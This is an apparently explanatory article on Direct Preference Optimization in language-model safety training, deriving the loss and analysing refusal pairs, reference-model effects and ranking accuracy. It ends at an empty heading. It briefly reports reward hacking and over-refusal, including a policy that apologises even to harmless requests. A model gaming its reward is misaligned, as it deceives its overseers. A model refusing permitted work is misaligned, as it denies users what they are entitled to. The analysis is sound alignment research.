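# Direct Preference Optimization for safety training: the loss, the reference model, and what it leaves unchanged

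## Background: training a language model to be harmless from comparisons

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which a person or another model has judged better. In safety training, the better response is usually a refusal or a safe answer, and the worse one gives the harmful help requested. DPO comes late in a model's training, so it starts from a model that can already write fluent answers and often already refuses some requests.

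### How a model assigns probability to a response

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the part of the response written so far, it gives a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

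$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, y_t is the response's token at position t, and y_{<t} is the sequence of tokens before it. The model is π, viewed as a probability distribution over responses. Researchers call it the policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a refusal probabilities of 0.6, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8. The probability of the whole refusal is their product, 0.216. Such products become tiny as responses get longer, so researchers use the natural logarithm, which turns the product into a sum: −0.51 − 0.69 − 0.11 − 0.22 = −1.53. This log-probability is measured in nats. A gap of one nat between two responses means one is about 2.7 times as likely as the other, and a gap of ten nats means it is about 22,000 times as likely.

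An ordinary answer of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.7, has a log-probability of about −71 nats, or a probability near 10⁻³¹. Any particular long response is therefore very unlikely, including the one the model ends up writing. The rate at which a model refuses a request is the sum of the probabilities of all the wordings a refusal could take. Preference training adjusts the probabilities of particular responses, but how often a user is refused depends on this sum.

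### Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

In pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters so that it gives higher probability to the actual next token across a very large body of text. People with all sorts of aims and skills wrote that text, so the model picks up a good deal that nobody would want it to repeat. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the method, gives the example of a misconception that half of people believe. A model should know about the misconception but not assert it in half of its answers. The paper describes the remaining work as selecting the desired behaviour from the model's wide knowledge and abilities.

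Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual next step. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but the text is now prompts paired with good example responses, and developers normally count only the response tokens in the loss (the number that training minimizes). SFT datasets can be much smaller than the pretraining data. For Index-1.9B, a small model from the Chinese video platform Bilibili, the developers cut a pool of more than ten million instruction–response pairs to fewer than 100,000 (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Index SLM Technical Report*).

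The training data at this stage often includes safety examples. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, lists about 86,000 safety prompts among the 2.25 million in the SFT data for its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Such a model has been trained on many refusals before DPO begins.

### Why developers collect comparisons

SFT shows a model what to write but cannot directly mark a response as bad. It also needs a person or another model to write the good response. Rafailov and colleagues point out that judging which of two responses is better is often easier than writing an expert one. In their own training runs, Li and colleagues found that preference learning helped most on tasks where a judge can tell better responses from worse ones but nobody could list all the good ones. Open-ended writing is one such task, and they put deciding which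 requests warrant refusal in much the same class.

One of their safety prompts is "How do I create a harmful computer virus?" The preferred response declines to give steps or guidance. According to the general description in *Addition by Subtraction* (2026), the other response in such a pair can contain harmful or prohibited content. For this prompt, that would be working instructions for the virus. Researchers call the preferred response "chosen" and the other "rejected", and write them as y_w and y_l, for winner and loser.

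The chosen refusal in the Bilibili example came from the model under training. Its developers put an instruction to refuse in the system prompt, the text that sets a model's behaviour before the user's turn, and kept the model's response. So the model could produce a decent refusal before training on any preference pairs, but it needed the instruction to do so.

### The reward-model route

Before DPO, the standard way to train on comparisons was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). After SFT, developers sample pairs of responses from the model and ask people which they prefer. They then train a second network, the reward model, to give each response a score r(x, y) that accounts for those choices. The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, according to which the chance that a labeller prefers y_w to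 y_l is

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^{−z}). Only the difference between the two scores matters. If the virus refusal and the virus instructions score the same, the model predicts an even split among labellers. A lead of one point for the refusal predicts that 73% prefer it, two points 88%, three points 95%. Training moves the scores so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible. The reward model is often a copy of the SFT model with one extra layer that outputs a single number.

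Reinforcement learning comes next. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (commonly proximal policy optimization, PPO) changes the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The quantity it tries to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses. In the second, π_θ is the policy being trained and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from which training started. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. To estimate it, we sample responses from the policy and average the difference, in nats, between each response's log-probability under the policy and under the reference model. The divergence is zero when the two models assign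 the same probabilities to all responses, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that the reference model would rarely write. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty for each nat of divergence.

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on the kind of text it was trained on, so a policy that moves far from that text can get high scores that don't reflect the quality of its answers. The penalty also keeps the policy's answers varied, whereas a policy trained without it may produce only a few high-scoring answers. In safety training, if refusals won most of the comparisons, a poor reward model might give a high score to any answer that opens with an apology. A policy trained to maximise that score without the penalty could end up apologising in response to every request, even a harmless one for a soup recipe.

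The procedure takes a lot of compute and is somewhat fragile. Developers must train several networks and generate text throughout training, and PPO needs another network, a critic, to estimate how good the policy's partial responses are. The common problems Liu and colleagues list include reward hacking (high scores without the quality they are supposed to measure) and collapse onto a narrow set of outputs.

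### DPO and its adoption

In May 2023, Rafailov and colleagues published DPO, which trains the policy directly on the pairs with a single classification loss. They showed that, under the Bradley-Terry model, this loss has the same optimum as the penalised objective above. DPO needs no separate reward model and no text generation during training, only a frozen reference model alongside the policy. In their experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO-based RLHF and matched or improved on it in summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

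According to Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, DPO caught on only after people worked out suitable data and settings, in particular surprisingly low learning rates. Wide adoption began with Zephyr-β, an open chat model released in October 2023, and Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2 and 3, and Nemotron 4 340B followed with DPO or variants of it. Lambert attributes DPO's popularity mostly to a lower barrier to entry, since it takes less compute and is easier to write from scratch. He also thinks online methods, which train on fresh samples from the current model, may ultimately achieve better results.

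Recent reports still describe DPO stages with safety data in them, though they give that data quite different weight:

- The Japanese group LLM-jp trained its LLM-jp-4 models with SFT and then DPO, and used no reinforcement learning at all. According to *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the developers sampled four responses to each prompt from the SFT model, had a judge model score them, and paired responses with a large gap in score. The only data source they added specifically for this stage was a set of safety instructions, for which the judge rated safety from 1 to 5 instead of helpfulness from 1 to 10.
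- Bilibili's developers aimed DPO at writing, instruction following and safety, with over 100,000 pairs in total.
- The Olmo 3 reasoning models went through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning. Safety prompts made up 11,881 of the 200,000 in the DPO set, about 6%. The team wanted DPO mainly for reasoning ability, so it took chosen responses from a strong model and rejected ones from a much weaker model, without a separate labelling of which response was safer.

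The safety score of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model barely changed with DPO, going from 64.8 after SFT to 65.3. It then rose to 68.8 after reinforcement learning and 83.6 after a much longer run of it, although none of the four prompt categories in that stage (mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat) was a safety category. A finished model's safety therefore may not come from the stage that contained the safety pairs. The models discussed here are all open-weight, and developers who keep their weights private may train differently.

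### Refusal, over-refusal and attack success

A refusal is a response that declines to do what the prompt asks, whether or not it explains why or offers something safer. The refusal rate is the share of harmful prompts that a model refuses. Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, such as how to kill a process on a computer, often because they resemble harmful ones. Some papers report it as a false refusal rate. Attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts that draw a harmful response, whether or not the prompts use a trick to get around the model's training. Another model usually decides whether a response is harmful, so the rate depends on the judge as well as the model being tested.

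A model can answer a harmful request with something vague or unhelpful, which is neither a refusal nor a successful attack, so the attack success rate can be lower than one minus the refusal rate. None of these figures is very informative alone, since a model that refused every prompt would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which tracks several model families through their training stages, reports that instruction tuning lowered attack success but also raised over-refusal on benign prompts.

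Even together, the two refusal rates can miss poor-quality refusals. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) compares SFT alone with SFT followed by DPO in Hausa, a major West African language. With DPO, the models refused every harmful test prompt and only 11% of the harmless ones, but 94–95% of those refusals were rated low quality. After SFT alone, 32% or 45% of responses to harmful prompts, depending on the training data, were rated medium or high. The paper concludes that SFT taught the models how to refuse and DPO taught them when to refuse. It attributes the low quality to DPO's objective, which rewards one response relative to another and gives no incentive for fluent Hausa.

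### A new behaviour, or a new frequency?

Other results fit that division of labour, though it may not hold everywhere. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to use DPO on small Brazilian-Portuguese models that complied with harmful requests. None reversed the compliance. In one run, the model separated the chosen from the rejected responses almost every time during training, but when it wrote freely it refused none of 16 harmful requests kept out of training. Both the test and the one-billion-parameter model are small. All three attempts came before the project's safety SFT, so the models had probably had little training in refusing.

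DPO can also reduce refusal, even when the preference pairs come from general chat. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) applied DPO to models that had finished SFT, using preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous models' answers. Refusal of harmful prompts dropped by 9.1 percentage points in one branch of models and by 6.8 in another, whose pretraining had ended differently.

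These findings suggest that DPO mainly changes how often a model does what it already could, and that it struggles to increase behaviour the model barely has. They are not conclusive, since the three failures on a small model could have had other causes, such as poor pairs or bad settings. If this interpretation is right, a model that now refuses the virus request still has everything it needs to answer it, and the training has only made that answer rarer. If it is wrong, the right pairs could teach a model something it could not do before.

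## The DPO loss, derived and worked through

The derivation starts from the existing RLHF objective, which is the average reward of the policy's responses minus β times the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues take the formula for the policy that maximises this objective, rearrange it to express the reward in terms of the policy, and substitute the result into the Bradley-Terry model. This substitution turns the loss for fitting a reward model into a loss for training the language model itself.

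### The best policy for a given reward

Take a single prompt x and any reward function r. The KL divergence is an average over the policy's own responses, so it fits inside the same sum as the reward:

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

The sum runs over every possible response. Dividing by −β changes the problem into minimising

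$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[ \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y) \right]$$

Now build a new distribution. Multiply the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β), then divide by the total so that the results add up to one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

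The total, Z(x), is the partition function. If we take the logarithm of π* and substitute it into the bracket above, the bracket becomes log(π/π*) − log Z(x). The quantity to minimise is then

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big) - \log Z(x)$$

Z(x) depends on the prompt, the reference model, the reward and β, but not on π, so only the KL term varies with π. The KL term is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so the best policy is π*, the reference distribution reweighted by exp(r/β).

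Suppose a model could give only three answers to the virus request from the previous section. The reference model assigns probability 0.2 to a refusal, 0.3 to a vague answer and 0.5 to working instructions. With β = 1 and rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the multipliers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Multiplying each probability by its multiplier and adding the products gives Z = 2.79. Dividing each product by Z gives the best policy, with probabilities of 0.53, 0.29 and 0.18. The instructions have the lowest reward but keep 18% of the probability, because removing them entirely would increase the KL penalty more than the expected reward.

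This step assumes that the policy can be any distribution over responses. It also assumes that the reference model gives every response a probability above zero, since multiplying zero by any number still gives zero. Language models formally meet this second condition because the function that converts their scores into token probabilities never outputs zero.

The formula for π* was published before DPO. It was hard to use directly because Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could write, and even estimating it takes a lot of compute.

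### From the reward to the loss

Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

For the refusal in the three-answer example, the first term is log(0.53/0.2), or 0.97, and log Z is 1.03. They add up to the reward of 2.

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The term β log Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels:

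$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

The cancellation removes the one quantity that was impractical to compute. Writing the reward as β log(π/π_ref) still allows every pattern of preferences that the Bradley-Terry model allows. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy, so rewards of 5, 4 and 3 in the example are equivalent to 2, 1 and 0. Rafailov and colleagues prove that each family of reward functions equivalent in this way contains exactly one that equals β log(π/π_ref) for some policy π.

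The last step replaces the unknown π* with the network in training, π_θ, and looks for the parameters that make the labellers' recorded choices as probable as possible. That is the same as minimising the average negative logarithm of their probability. Write r_θ(x, y) for β log(π_θ/π_ref), the implicit reward of a response. The DPO loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[ \log \sigma\big( r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l) \big) \Big]$$

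where the average runs over the preference pairs. The implicit reward is positive if training has made the response more likely than it was under the reference model, and negative if training has made it less likely. The difference between the implicit rewards of the chosen and the rejected response is the reward margin. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) groups the four log-probabilities in the margin in another way, as the policy's log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one, minus the reference model's log-odds. Multiplying that difference by β gives the margin again.

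Each pair needs four log-probabilities, two from the policy and two from the reference model. The reference model never changes, so developers can compute its log-probabilities for the whole dataset before training starts. According to Lambert, this halves peak memory use compared with running both models side by side.

### What the loss assumes about people and data

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that all the choices come from a single reward function. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes two ways real preferences violate this assumption. People can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when a different quality decides each comparison. Labellers can also disagree, and pairwise choices alone are not enough to recover the distinct groups among them. In safety data, one labeller might want a refusal to a question about picking locks, while another considers it a harmless hobby. If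 labellers split evenly, the best-fitting reward function gives the refusal and the answer equal scores, which matches neither group's opinion.

The loss also doesn't account for the strength of a preference. A refusal that was only slightly preferred to a cautious partial answer counts as much as one that was strongly preferred to bomb-making instructions. Lambert lists this as one reason for the many later variants of DPO.

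Rafailov and colleagues assume that both responses in each pair came from the reference model. Public datasets often break this assumption because an unknown model wrote the responses. In that case, they first fine-tune a model on the chosen responses and use the result as the reference.

The least realistic assumption is that the policy can be any distribution over responses. A language model has billions of parameters, but there are far more combinations of prompt and response, so a change that makes one response more likely also changes the probabilities of others. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out the consequences. DPO finds the implicit reward closest to the true one among those the network can express, giving more weight to comparisons that appear more often in the data. If the network can express the true reward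 exactly, DPO and RLHF arrive at the same policy. If it can't, the policy DPO produces depends on how often each comparison appears, and may be worse than the model before training.

Their example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities in proportion to e^θ, e^{−θ} and 1. At the start θ is zero, so all three are equally likely. Nearly all the comparisons in the data are between the response worth 2 and the response worth 1. People mostly prefer the one worth 2, so training has to raise θ to fit their choices, which makes the response worth 3 less likely. If θ reached 0.5, the average reward would drop from 2 to about 1.88. The example assumes unlimited comparisons that follow the true rewards, so mislabelled or scarce data do not cause the drop. RLHF with the true reward could not lower the average.

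A one-parameter policy is an extreme case. Gopalan and colleagues also tested AuxDPO, a version of the loss with extra variables that compensate for the network's limits, and it matched held-out human preferences better than DPO did on real language models. This suggests that the problem also occurs outside toy examples, but it doesn't show how large the problem is in safety training. A dataset that only compares refusals with harmful answers would be lopsided in a similar way, since it wouldn't show whether a curt refusal is better or worse than one that offers safe help.

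### The gradient

To see what a training step does, write u for the reward margin of a pair. The slope of −log σ(u) is −σ(−u), and only the policy's two log-probabilities depend on the parameters θ. If we omit the prompt x from the notation, the gradient of the loss is therefore

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[ \sigma(-u)\, \nabla_\theta \big( \log \pi_\theta(y_w) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l) \big) \Big]$$

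Training moves the parameters against the gradient, which cancels the minus sign in front. The y_w term pushes up the log-probability of the chosen response, as SFT on that response would. The y_l term pushes down the log-probability of the rejected response, which SFT cannot do.

The weight σ(−u) scales both pushes equally. It is the probability, under the Bradley-Terry model with the implicit reward, that the labeller would have made the opposite choice. A pair with a margin of −2, which the implicit reward orders wrongly, has a weight of 0.88. At a margin of 2 the weight is 0.12, and at 4 it is 0.02. As *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) points out, every pair starts with a margin of zero and a weight of one half, and the weight falls continuously as the margin grows. It never reaches zero, so training keeps widening the margin of every pair, but more and more slowly.

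(Anyone checking this against the DPO paper should use the formula in its main text. The appendix swaps the chosen and rejected responses partway through, which would make the weight grow as training succeeds. Lambert's step-by-step derivation has the correct order.)

Rafailov and colleagues also trained models without the weight, using a baseline called unlikelihood training. It raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with an optional fixed coefficient on the rejected response's term. On summarisation it produced almost no usable text. One summary of a post about a relationship began with "girl" and then repeated "when" for line after line. They attribute this failure to the unconstrained minimisation of likelihood, and for this reason they left the method out of their summarisation and dialogue comparisons.

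A log-probability has no lower bound, so a downward push of constant strength can keep lowering it indefinitely. Rejected responses are mostly ordinary sentences, and pushing hard enough against them probably damages the probabilities of common words that any good answer needs. The baseline also had no tie to the reference model, because the reference log-probabilities appear in DPO's gradient only inside the weight. We therefore can't tell from its failure whether a weight that shrank without using a reference model would have been enough.

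### A worked pair

Consider one preference pair for the virus request, with β = 0.1. The chosen response is a particular refusal, and the rejected response supplies the instructions. The reference model assigns them log-probabilities of −30 and −20, respectively. This gap of ten nats makes the rejected response about 22,000 times as likely as this refusal. Suppose that after some training the policy assigns them log-probabilities of −28 and −26.

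| | Start of training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the refusal | −30 | −28 |
| Log-probability of the compliant answer | −20 | −26 |
| Implicit reward of the refusal | 0 | 0.2 |
| Implicit reward of the compliant answer | 0 | −0.6 |
| Reward margin | 0 | 0.8 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.371 |
| Gradient weight | 0.50 | 0.31 |

When a DPO run starts with the policy as a copy of the reference model, both log-ratios are zero. The initial loss is therefore −log σ(0) = log 2 ≈ 0.693, whatever the data.

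After training, the refusal has gained 2 nats and the compliant answer has lost 6. Multiplying by β = 0.1 gives implicit rewards of 0.2 and −0.6, a margin of 0.8. Grouping the terms as log-odds gives the same margin, because the refusal trailed by 10 nats under the reference model and now trails by 2, and 0.1 times that 8-nat gain is 0.8. Since σ(0.8) is 0.69, the implicit rewards now imply that 69% of labellers would prefer the refusal. The loss is −log 0.69, or 0.371. The gradient weight is 1 − 0.69 = 0.31, down from 0.5 at the first step, so later steps on this pair are weighted less than two-thirds as heavily as the first.

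The compliant answer's log-probability under the policy is still 2 nats higher than the refusal's, so the compliant answer is about 7.4 times as likely. If these were the only two responses the model could write, it would supply the instructions 88% of the time. Training has improved the refusal's odds by a factor of nearly 3,000, but they started at 22,000 to one against. A real model can word a refusal in many other ways, so its refusal rate cannot be calculated from one pair.

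### What a low loss leaves open

The loss for this pair depends on how much each log-probability changed, and only on the difference between the two changes. Many outcomes give exactly the same loss:

| Refusal | Compliant answer | Change in refusal | Change in compliant answer | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −28 | −26 | +2 | −6 | 0.8 | 0.371 |
| −22 | −20 | +8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.371 |
| −38 | −36 | −8 | −16 | 0.8 | 0.371 |

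In the bottom row, the policy is less likely than the original model to write this refusal. The probabilities of all responses must add up to one, so the probability that both answers lost has gone to other responses. The loss on this pair doesn't show whether those are better refusals, harmful answers in different words, or nonsense.

Falls of this kind are common in practice. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained Pythia-410M, a small open model, with standard DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. On average, the log-probability of chosen responses fell by 11.90 nats and that of rejected responses by 26.35. The gap between them widened by 14.45 nats, so the training worked well by the measure DPO optimizes.

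The worked pair also shows that the implicit reward can order two responses correctly while the policy orders them wrongly. The refusal has the higher implicit reward, 0.2 against −0.6, but the lower probability. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, distinguish reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward, from ranking accuracy, the share in which the policy gives it the higher probability. They consider ranking accuracy more important because the policy alone generates the responses users receive.

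The two can differ a great deal. Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on the same Anthropic comparisons and followed 1,000 of the training pairs. By the point of lowest validation loss, the policy had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs the reference model ranked wrongly. The loss fell mostly because margins widened on pairs the model already ranked correctly. They also tested released chat models, including Llama 2 7B Chat and a DPO-trained version of Zephyr, and most had a ranking accuracy below 60% on common preference datasets.

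Ranking accuracy is also an imperfect measure, because longer responses tend to have lower log-probabilities whatever their quality. Chen and colleagues use it to study how training works and don't recommend it as a score for finished models. They also derive how low the loss on a pair must go before the model ranks the pair correctly, which depends on how strongly the reference model favoured the wrong response.

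A developer who watches only the loss and reward accuracy could therefore conclude that a model has learned to refuse, even though it still mostly complies. This may have happened in the Brazilian-Portuguese run described earlier.

### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks. In the most controlled one, GPT-2-large, a model of under a billion parameters, was trained to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so they could measure each policy's reward and its KL divergence from the reference model. Across 22 training runs with several methods, DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence, even compared with PPO that had direct access to the classifier's scores.

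The summarisation experiment used GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, and human preferences over summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared summaries from the DPO and PPO models with human-written ones. It preferred DPO's about 61% of the time and PPO's 57% when both models always chose the most probable next token. Human judges comparing the two methods directly chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had seen in preference training, DPO won 36% of comparisons with human-written summaries and PPO won 26%.

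The evidence from dialogue is weaker. The experiment used Pythia-2.8B and Anthropic's 170,000 helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose answers GPT-4 rated higher than the chosen responses in the dataset. The comparison with PPO was indirect, because Rafailov and colleagues could not get a publicly available PPO model to perform better than the untuned Pythia model. As a rough substitute for PPO, they had the model generate 128 answers and used a reward model to select the best. DPO performed about as well as that or better.

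None of this tested harmlessness. The dialogue dataset contains comparisons about harm, but GPT-4 was instructed to judge only which response was "more helpful", so a model that gave clear directions for something dangerous could have won. GPT-4 also did not judge accuracy strictly. In one published example, it preferred DPO's answer about the civil rights movement even though the answer described African Americans as the dominant racial and ethnic group in the United States at the time.

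*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) later compared the methods on the Anthropic data and on SafeRLHF, a set of more than 30,000 expert comparisons, and this time it measured harm. On SafeRLHF, both methods made responses less harmful, but PPO's were more helpful. On the Anthropic data, GPT-4 preferred PPO's responses to DPO's, and an iterated version of DPO ranked between the two. In a 2025 version of his chapter, Lambert summed up several such comparisons and put DPO and its variants slightly behind reinforcement learning. He added that the choice of data often matters far more than the algorithm.

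## What the frozen reference model determines

In the worked pair, the loss fell by almost half, but the policy still gave the compliant answer a higher probability than the refusal, because the reference model had given the refusal a log-probability ten nats lower before training began. DPO measures every change from that starting point, so a loss of 0.371 doesn't show whether the policy now gives the chosen response the higher probability. That also depends on how far behind the chosen response started.

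### Starting from the reference model's order

Chen and colleagues group the four log-probabilities in the loss by model. With the prompt x left out of the notation, the loss on one pair becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big( \beta\,[\,m + c\,] \big), \qquad m = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_\theta(y_l)}, \qquad c = \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}$$

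The first term in the bracket, m, is the policy's log-ratio, which is the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, in nats. The second, c, is the reference model's log-ratio with the subtraction reversed, so a positive c means that the reference model gives the rejected response the higher probability. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) describes c as a constant offset for each example, since training can change only m.

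At the first step the policy is a copy of the reference model, so its own log-ratio is −c and the bracket is zero. To rank the pair correctly, the policy must raise its log-ratio to zero, a gain of c nats for the chosen response over the rejected one. If c is negative, the policy already ranks the pair correctly at the first step.

The loss depends on how many nats the policy has gained over the reference model, not on how many more it needs to prefer the chosen response. Suppose the policy has gained 5 nats on each of two pairs, one with c = 10 and one with c = −10. With β = 0.1, both pairs have a loss of 0.474 and a gradient weight of 0.38. But only the first still needs correcting, because its rejected response leads by 5 nats, while the chosen response in the second leads by 15.

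### The loss at which a pair flips

A pair flips when the policy's own log-ratio reaches zero. The bracket then contains only c, so the loss is −log σ(βc). The loss falls steadily as the policy's log-ratio rises, so any higher loss means the pair is still in the wrong order. Chen and colleagues state in Theorem 4.1 that the policy correctly ranks a pair with reference log-ratio c if and only if the pair's DPO loss is at most −log σ(βc), where a tie counts as correct.

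For β = 0.1, the thresholds are:

| Reference log-ratio c (nats) | Loss at the flip | Gradient weight at the flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |

The worked pair has c = 10. Its loss is 0.371 and must fall to 0.313, which means its reward margin must rise from 0.8 to 1.

At c = 50, the loss has to fall to about a hundredth of its starting value before the flip. By then, the gradient weight has also shrunk to about 1% of its starting value.

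The theorem is algebra and doesn't show that DPO fails. Whether it does depends on how large c is in real data and how often training moves the pairs with a large c. A gain of 10 nats is not exceptional, since the gap between chosen and rejected responses widened by more than 14 nats on average in the run by Mouiche and Bahi.

Chen and colleagues print a few of Anthropic's comparison pairs with their values of c for Pythia 2.8B. In the hardest one, a user says they will check whether a VPN service is trustworthy. The chosen response is a long paragraph of advice and the rejected one is "You're welcome." Here c is 457.6, so if β were 0.1, the loss would have to fall to about 10⁻²⁰ before the pair flipped. The pair's loss after training, averaged over three runs, was 3.05, well above the initial 0.693, so in at least one run the policy favored the rejected response more than the reference model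 did. The other two hard examples also ended above 0.693. The theorem predicts that such pairs won't flip, but not that their loss will rise. Updates from other pairs probably raised it.

Three more pairs have a c between 0.26 and 0.45, so a tiny gain would correct them. Two of these ended with losses of 0.19 and 0.16, low enough to flip at a β of 0.1. The third ended at 0.86. (The paper's list of pairs that the reference model strongly ranks correctly is less reliable. Its figures imply a log-probability below −675 for the question "What is a twice-baked potato?", which is hardly possible for five words.)

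An earlier argument that the starting model matters is weaker. In *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024) treat the gradient as a field over the probabilities of the two responses. They find that its size and direction vary by region, and conclude that poor SFT can leave a model in a region where DPO makes slow progress. But they ran no experiments, and they drew the field with both reference probabilities set to one. In an ordinary run, each response's probability is divided by its own reference probability, so every pair starts at the same point of the field, however good the SFT was.

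### The policy that perfect training would produce

Suppose DPO had unlimited comparisons and a policy that could take any form. Dividing the best policy's probability for the chosen response by its probability for the rejected one cancels Z(x). This leaves the reference odds multiplied by exp((r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))/β). Under the Bradley-Terry model, the exponential of the reward difference equals the odds that a rater prefers the chosen response. If α is the share of raters who prefer it, then

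$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left( \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \right)^{1/\beta}$$

In the worked pair, the reference odds are 1 to 22,000 against the refusal, and 1/β is 10. If three in four raters prefer the refusal, the rater odds are 3 to 1. Since 3¹⁰ is about 59,000, perfect training would make the refusal 2.7 times as likely as the compliant answer. If only two in three raters prefer it, the rater odds are 2 to 1. Since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, the compliant answer would remain about 22 times as likely.

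The break-even share of raters, at which the ideal odds equal one, is σ(βc). This is 73% for the worked pair and 99.3% for a pair with c = 50. Even with perfect training, a majority of raters is therefore not always enough to make their preferred response the more likely one. RLHF with a perfect reward model would give the same odds, because the limit comes from the KL penalty that both methods share.

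*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives the same condition from the rewards. If the true reward of the chosen response exceeds that of the rejected one by no more than βc, the best policy does not make the chosen response more likely than the rejected one. The paper also defines an "undesirable solution space", the set of policies that favor the rejected response less than the reference model does but still favor it. The trained policy is in this space for the worked pair.

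They also claim that DPO and RLHF have different objectives whenever the condition fails. This looks too strong, because the derivation of DPO uses only the difference between two rewards and never requires the best policy to make the chosen response more likely than the rejected one. By their own formula, RLHF's best policy also ranks the two responses in the wrong order in these cases. Their criticism is more convincing as an objection to the objective that DPO and RLHF share, since a developer may want the refusal to be more likely than the harmful answer, and minimising the DPO loss does not require that.

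The ideal formula also requires the odds of the raters' preferences to multiply across pairs. If raters prefer a helpful refusal to a curt one by two to one, and the curt refusal to the instructions by two to one, the Bradley-Terry model requires them to prefer the helpful refusal to the instructions by four to one. If they actually prefer it by ten to one, no policy can satisfy the formula for all three pairs, even though they rank the three responses consistently. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that a larger network can't remove this kind of error.

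A limited network can miss the ideal even when c is zero for every pair, as in the three-response example from Gopalan and colleagues. After DPO on their lopsided data, the best response had the lowest probability, 0.21. With ten comparisons for each pair instead, it had the highest, 0.48.

### How often real models rank pairs correctly

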